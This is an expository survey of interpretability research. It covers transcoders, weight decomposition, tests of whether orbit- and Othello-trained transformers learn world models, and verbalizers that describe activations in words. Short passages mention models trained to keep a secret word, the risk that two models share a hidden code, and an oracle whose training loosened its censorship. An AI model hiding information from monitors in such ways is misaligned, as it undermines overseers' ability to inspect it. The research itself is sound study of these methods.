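Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a simpler substitute, which kept only the most active neurons and adjusted their combined output with a trained linear map. It reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but with it in place, the model's final predictions stayed closer to those of the original model. Some of what a transcoder learns to reduce its error therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

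The features without matching neurons may still be useful, since superposition could explain part of the mismatch and the Jacobian measures only responses to small changes. But a study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B found a similar pattern. Among the transcoder features that wrote to the relevant part of the activations, only those that matched neurons had strong effects. Removing the contributions of these matched features reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

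Transcoders are easier to judge when researchers already know the units a layer uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. They then trained a transcoder with 8,192 features, 8 of them active at a time, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest transcoder feature was 0.71. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's output had an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.47. The transcoder, which imitates the layer's computation, matched the neurons better than the autoencoder, which reconstructs the layer's output, but its features still differed clearly from the neurons despite its small error.

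Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. The new layer's error was 7.8%, but a typical neuron in it drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One new neuron combined original neurons involved in predicting body parts, verbs and expressions of time. The two layers gave similar outputs, but a description of one layer's neurons would have been wrong for the other.

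### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into parts instead of building a substitute. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version, in which the parts should be simple and add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that each part in this version took up as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on guessing in advance how many parts each input would need.

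Their stochastic version splits each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … .

Each piece reads one direction, v, from the activations and writes another, u. For each input, small trained networks estimate every piece's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the network's output. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 may keep all, some or none of it. Another penalty pushes g towards 0, so g should stay high only for pieces the network needs.

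This method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested, including some on which the earlier method had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers.

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking that the answer stays the same is not a sufficient test of a decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with one piece for each training example. Each piece is a made-up set of weights that reproduces the network's answer on its example and counts as important only for that example. One more piece makes everything add up to the real weights. Keeping only the important piece gives the right answer every time, but the decomposition is just a lookup table, like Olah's memorised feature extended to the whole dataset. It fails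 when some of the supposedly unimportant pieces stay in place, because they interfere with the answer.

Their own method, VPD, therefore searches for the most damaging combinations of unimportant pieces as well as trying random ones. They used it to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. When allowed eight times as many pieces, VPD still used about the same number, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra features.

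Bushnaq and colleagues tested some of the pieces by intervening on them. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing two pieces lowered this to 4.6%, and the model gave other closing symbols higher probabilities. They also edited a piece that responded to the beginnings of emoticons, to make the model complete them as surprised faces such as ":o". The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a favourable task.

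VPD's account of the model is still incomplete. With only the important pieces in place, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing certain combinations of unimportant pieces also destroyed the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such combinations and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that perfect robustness would be too strict a requirement, but they don't know how much is enough. They also traced which pieces influence one another, but didn't fully explain how the model's neurons combine them.

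In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a different method, ASPD, to single weight matrices from models with up to 8 billion parameters, and to all 72 matrices in the much smaller GPT-2 small. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they showed a language model four examples that activated one piece and one example from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the language model chose correctly 57% of the time with ASPD's pieces and 22% with VPD's, compared with 20% for guessing.

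ASPD is easier to scale because it trains the pieces to reproduce the output of one matrix, without following the effects through the rest of the network. This makes it more like a transcoder, and Cao and colleagues describe transcoders as a special case of their approach. They left out VPD's ablation training after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. But that training rules out lookup tables, so ASPD needs separate tests of whether the network uses the pieces it finds.

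One such test on Qwen-3-8B involved choosing a feature of the matrix's output and removing the pieces that seemed to affect it most. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when random pieces were removed. For VPD's pieces, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

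## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

Parameter decomposition and the methods before it study a trained network without training it further. Another approach is to train the network a little more on a new task and see how it generalises. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a transformer that predicts the orbits of planets.

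In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where the planets would be, but it didn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling objects and tides, for which Kepler's ellipses are no help. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned something like Newton's law.

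The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

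The researchers used Newton's law to generate every orbit, so the law is true of these data. The orbits also fit Kepler's ellipses, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The network's accuracy therefore can't show whether it uses forces, ellipses or something else.

### The inductive bias probe

After seeing a few examples, any learning system has to guess about the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some guesses to others. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newton's mechanics should prefer guesses that depend on the quantities in that theory. Unlike a probing classifier, their inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network (trains it further) on many small artificial tasks and checks how it extrapolates.

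The simplest case is a piece that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. A network sees only the moves: left, right or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences and look at its predictions for new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores:

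respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A network that always predicts 0 does perfectly on the first score and fails the second. Two positions often share a label by chance, so the researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top choice of next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

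For orbits, the state is a planet's position and velocity relative to its star, along with the masses of both. These numbers vary continuously, so each artificial task used a weighted sum of them as the label. The researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state and learned from the same kind of labels. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, it should have made similar predictions for two states whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

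### Looking for a force law

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the positions. At the other positions, it predicted both the direction and the size of the force poorly.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in simulated systems, then looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They used symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of variables and operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could use the two masses and the distance, along with addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas. Two of them were

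F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1 / (1/r + m₂).

The first formula doesn't contain the distance, and its value is always between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The oracle for this test predicted each force by averaging the forces in the two most similar states from training. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search could find the law from good predictions.

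Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But they describe the samples as random selections from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. A simpler interpretation is that no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. The formulas are evidence against the network using Newton's law, but they probably don't describe what it does compute.

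The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion:

m₁a = G m₁m₂ / r², so a = G m₂ / r².

Light and heavy planets therefore follow the same orbit, and a network that sees only positions can't work out the planet's mass or the size of the force on it. The oracle received the mass directly. To help the transformer, the researchers included two correct forces from each test system in its fine-tuning data. In principle, one force is enough, because a force of 4 at distance 1 implies a force of 1 at distance 2. But the transformer had to remember this information separately for each system.

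Two other results suggest that missing masses don't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and both masses can be inferred from their paths. The formula recovered from this network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The force at least falls with distance, but not as Newton's law requires.

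### Reading and editing an Othello board

Earlier experiments on the board game Othello had seemed to show that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn the underlying state. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a disc can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

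In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules, but its top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

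A probe with one hidden layer could predict the colour of each square from the network's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board and found an average of 0.12 errors, down from 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

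*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler description of the same network. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached about 75% accuracy, but linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. The network represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, and the predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reported that seven language models trained on Othello also learned the board's layout.

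Vafa and colleagues' own Othello transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but on the inductive bias probe it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer that learned the probe's small tasks from random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had apparently made the network worse at telling boards apart.

The reason may be that different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its predicted board frequently matched the real ones. They conclude that such networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

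These results are compatible because the experiments test different things. The edits show that information about the board affects the network's choice of moves, which is strong evidence that the network uses this information in the task it was trained on. The inductive bias probe shows that the network doesn't reliably generalise based on the board when it learns something new from 100 examples. The editing experiments also measured success only by the legal moves, so a network that ignored differences between boards with the same legal moves could still have passed.

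Vafa and colleagues found that learning Othello helped the transformer with another task. When they fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "world model". According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have begun to agree that it means an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of the process behind the data. The Othello network has a world model in this sense. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to rely on the state in new tasks.

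Even a successful edit doesn't show how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, JackS and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, found many rules that each cover a small part of the board, much like the heuristics in arithmetic. One rule changes the network's estimate of three squares in a row when someone has played next to them and two of them are occupied. This rule sometimes assigns a square to the wrong player, and later layers correct the mistake. An eight-layer transformer can't update the board after each of 60 moves, because that would take too many steps in sequence.

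The network may not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions as intended late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably combines several methods.

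### What fine-tuning can change

The distinction between old and new tasks also matters for orbits. Suppose a network calculates the force exactly in order to predict a planet's next position. Fine-tuning changes its weights to fit new labels, and the network may fit them without using the force calculation, in a way that fails on new examples. The poor predictions would then show that the network did not reuse the calculation for the new task, but not that it had never used it. Vafa and colleagues present their method as a test of how a model learns, not of what its fixed representations contain.

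Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the very knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of obtaining the force in 50 tests on unfamiliar systems:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
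| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the units that had changed most contained less information about speed and distance from the star. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data. The star's mass was 1 in every example, although it had varied widely in the original training, so the network could fit the new data without features that the original training had required.

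This is a good reason not to treat a failed fine-tuning test as proof that a network lacks a concept. However, a correlation of 0.91 does not show that the network predicts orbits by calculating forces. Over a short time Δt,

(next position) − 2 × (current position) + (previous position) ≈ a · Δt²,

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Any network that has worked out the next position therefore contains most of what a linear probe needs to estimate the acceleration, even if it found that position by continuing an ellipse. Symbolic regression on the probe's output also gave only an approximate law, consisting of 1/r² plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and the star's mass.

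### When a transformer fits an ellipse and when it represents a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what a transformer would need to learn Newton's description. Their answer was three general assumptions, or inductive biases, none of which involves gravity.

The first is spatial smoothness, meaning that the network should treat nearby places as similar. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own embedding. These embeddings started random, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn the layout of space from the data. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, the best linear prediction of each coordinate from its embeddings had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points.

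They studied the problem further with simple waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training positions, the part of the map that a linear reading missed followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes this error about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2, so finer bins need much more data. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a network can't calculate a force without knowing the distance. This may be too strong, since they acknowledge that the network could store the map in a nonlinear form, and its accurate predictions suggest that it recovered the positions somehow.

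The simplest solution is to give the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that grow as the network feeds its own predictions back in, so that the predicted planet often falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. To address this, they introduced the second assumption, stability, by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a noise level of 0.1, its predictions became much more reliable. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates outperformed bins at every amount of training data they tested.

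These two changes gave accurate predictions but not Newton's law. For that, the network needed a third assumption, temporal locality, which limits it to the most recent positions. Newton's law requires only two, as rearranging the formula for acceleration shows:

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢΔt².

Here rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, and aᵢ is its acceleration, which points towards the star. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, we can choose units in which G times the star's mass is 1, and use Δt = 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, it would move to (1.020, 0.199) without gravity. Gravity changes the first coordinate by −1 × 0.2² = −0.04, which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle.

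Liu and colleagues trained transformers with a context of either 2 or 100 positions. They used linear probes to look for quantities describing the force and quantities describing the ellipse, including its length, its width and the direction of the planet's closest approach to the star.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
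| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Between these extremes, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as they received more positions. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law both correctly describe the same orbits, but the network that represented the ellipse best also predicted most accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which matters less when a network can fit a curve to many points. Someone looking for Newton's law would therefore have been wrong to choose the most accurate network.

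When the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse, so the network given two positions could have calculated the ellipse too. It represented the force much more precisely, which is some evidence that it took the Newtonian route. But this evidence comes only from probes, and the R² of 0.9 for the ellipse is also high. A stronger test would be to change the network's internal representation of the force and see whether the planet's predicted path bends by the right amount.

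The solution may also need adjusting for the original problem. In Liu and colleagues' data, every star had the same mass, so the network could learn the strength of gravity once. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so you can't work out from them how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls.

The choice of method would matter if something disturbed an orbit, for example if a collision knocked a planet onto a new path. A network that calculates the force from two positions could continue correctly as soon as it had two positions from after the collision, but a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using many from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect networks that learn the underlying mechanism to do better in unfamiliar situations like this, but they call this speculation.

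### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

Earlier researchers had recovered the law of gravity from a network by building much more physics into it. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their graph network, which represents objects and the connections between them, calculates an interaction for each pair of bodies and applies it to both in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the interactions on each body and divides by a learned number to get the acceleration. The learned number plays the role of mass, because acceleration equals force divided by mass under Newton's second law.

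The network only had to learn how the interaction depends on the masses and the distance. Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that learned this, and the best formula had the same form as Newton's law of gravity. This formula is better evidence about the mechanism than one fitted to a fine-tuned network's answers, because every prediction of the original network passes through the part that the formula describes.

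The formula still didn't match the network exactly, and it described the solar system better than it described the network. The network's predicted orbits began to drift from the real ones after several months, while the formula's stayed accurate for longer. When the researchers replaced the network's learned interaction with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

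## Descriptions of activations in words: the model or its input

A verbalizer is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in words, rather than producing a formula as symbolic regression does. It works from the activations themselves, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had only the conversation to work from when someone asked how it had added 36 and 59. A verbalizer describes the activations from one text, unlike an automatic label for an SAE feature, which summarises many texts.

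Suppose the target reads the words "United States", and the verbalizer answers that the currency is the dollar. The target may have recalled the dollar, and the verbalizer may have found it in the activations. Or the verbalizer may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the dollar from its own training. The answer is correct in both cases, but in the second it reveals only what a person could learn about the target from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

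### Patchscopes and LIT

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of verbalizer. One of them, Patchscopes, needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Researchers run the target on a text and save the last token's activation at one layer. They then give the verbalizer a placeholder token and a prompt such as "The name of the city is". While the verbalizer processes the prompt, they replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one, and the verbalizer continues its computation from there.

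Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer first. Its training examples come from conversations in which a model is instructed how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and LIT trains it to give the known answer. LIT takes the activations of every token in the text from one layer of the target and inserts them into the verbalizer's first layer.

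In most experiments the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, because different models represent information differently. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on activations from Llama, it got no currencies right, while a Llama verbalizer got 79% right. But a copy has all the target's general knowledge, so it can often answer a question about the world without finding the answer in the activations.

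### Answering from the text alone

Earlier studies had tested verbalizers on six categories of fact, including countries' currencies, athletes' sports and the constellations that stars belong to. Li and colleagues added a baseline, which gave the same language model the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
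|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though Li and colleagues followed earlier practice by inserting the activation into each layer of the verbalizer in turn and accepting a correct answer from any layer. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' sports and positions, but worse on where foods come from. The scoring favoured LIT slightly, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens and the baseline tended to be wordier.

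LIT was not given the text, so it must have used information from the activations. To test whether the text alone would have been enough, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations. They gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which answered the questions without any activations, and its average accuracy was again 0.64. When they rebuilt the text from a single activation, the best version averaged about 0.31, which was lower than Patchscopes achieved with all its attempts but much higher than the 0.10 it achieved with one.

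A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has access to the target's processing, because a system without access does equally well. But this doesn't show that verbalizers never have access. LIT might have read the dollar directly from the target's activations and still got the same score.

### When the two models know different facts

A better test uses facts that only one of the models has learned. Li and colleagues made up a set of people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music, and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, these attributes were typical of people with similar names, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%,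 which suggests that its earlier score did not come from privileged information. Given the new target's activations, the verbalizer produced answers that matched the old, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the new target had learned.

In another version, the attributes were invented too, so no model could guess them from a name. The results below are averages over the six attributes:

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
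|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Accuracy depended on what the verbalizer had learned, and what the target had learned made no visible difference. A verbalizer that faithfully translated the target's activations would have done well in the first two rows and failed in the third.

The zeros are weaker evidence against the verbalizer than they seem, because it would have had to spell out invented words it had never seen. The other two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned the list could get some right by guessing. Even a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read from them. Li and colleagues also used fairly small models and mostly question-answering tasks, so larger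 verbalizers or ones with broader training might do better.

### Activation oracles

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper appeared in 2025, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded to it with a more general verbalizer. They combined LIT's training questions with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations it receives. This gave them about a million examples. The oracle adds each of the target's activations v to its own activation h at a placeholder:

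h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so an oracle can accept activations of any size.

To test for privileged information, they used models that other researchers had trained to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the prompt, and the oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model.

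Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with fictional people, using their own version of the shuffled data. The open-weight oracles named about 14% of the attributes correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles had not been trained on these facts, so some of the information must have come from the target models. Their accuracy was still low, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty.

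*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an independent test of the released oracles. The researchers gave a model two versions of each problem, one complete and one missing information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They found 54 phrases, like "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both versions. They gave the oracle the activations from each phrase and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

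We would expect this from an oracle that recovers the nearby words and guesses the rest, though the activations at such bland phrases may not have contained the missing information either. In another test, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship it inherited from the original model. The oracle did better at detecting interference. When the researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before the text showed any change.

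A shorter account of the same work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changes the training as well, using questions that can't be answered from nearby text, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and invented content. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), further training can leave an oracle unable to report a specific concept that is present in the activations, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent.

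### Rebuilding activations from a description

Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train a verbalizer on, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. One describes an activation h in a few short paragraphs, and the other reconstructs the activation as ĥ from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The paper measures success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for doing no better than always predicting the average activation. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

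A false description can still let the second model rebuild the activation. Suppose the first model writes "a recipe" whenever the text is about dogs, and "dogs" whenever it is a recipe. The second model can learn the swap and rebuild every activation, although every description is false. To discourage such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries Claude wrote of the texts that produced the activations, and penalise the first model for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

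*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested the effect of bad initial summaries by training an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on false statements that Claude wrote about each text. Its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained on ordinary summaries, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Even for the ordinary NLA, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before reconstruction training.

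A few true details may account for most of an NLA's FVE. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up, and an NLA that described only the end of the text still reached an FVE of 0.67. The NLA for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 made more accurate claims, although its FVE was only 0.61. Of its claims, 64% of those about general themes and 24% of those about specific details were correct.

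Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the reconstruction cycle worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

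### How the makers check for invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split each description into claims and check them against the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a source that the text didn't mention. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, though this was unreliable for individual claims. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so the descriptions probably didn't rely on a hidden code shared by the two models.

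All these checks concern the text or the wording of the description. Claims about what the target is thinking can't be checked against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them by intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot, and asked for the second. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to end the second with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time.

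This is much better evidence of use than reconstruction is, because the edit changed what the target did. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a result ties the activation to the answer, but point out that it doesn't establish what the activation represents. The edit might work like an extra instruction to write about mice, whether or not the original description correctly identified a plan.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* shows why such interventions need controls. The language model Gemma answered a maths problem wrongly, and the NLA's description seemed to reveal the mistake. Editing the mistake out of the description and applying the difference made Gemma answer correctly. But a corresponding change from a different problem also fixed the answer 17% of the time.

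The same study looked for signs of reasoning when models had to answer maths problems without writing anything down first. On the 123 easiest problems, 16% of the descriptions before Gemma's correct answers looked anything like reasoning, compared with 1 of 78 before its wrong ones. An activation oracle for another model, Qwen3, could be made to write fluent solutions with the correct answer. It did so about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably reconstructing the problem and solving it itself.

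### Evidence of more than the text

Some experiments rule out the input text as the only source of the descriptions. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave the same message to three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, and applied one unchanged verbalizer to all three. It produced three different answers, when recovering the text could have produced only one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA could generally describe lightly retrained versions of its original model without further training of the NLA itself.

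In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model had but could not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The essays did contain the information, since the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 could easily get it from them, but prompting Qwen3-8B didn't bring it out.

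This information is privileged by Li and colleagues' definition, even though it concerns the input. The activations may well have contained it. But the NLA started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, and its training could have made it more likely or better able to draw such conclusions from text it had recovered, just as an oracle's training reduced censorship. Running the trained verbalizer on the essays alone would help distinguish these explanations.

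### Predicting what the target will do

A description that explains a model's behaviour should help someone predict how that behaviour will change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes makers of both activation oracles and NLAs, tested this on thousands of behaviours that models had shown without special training. For example, when asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

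Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The tools influenced individual answers but misled the model about as often as they helped it. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

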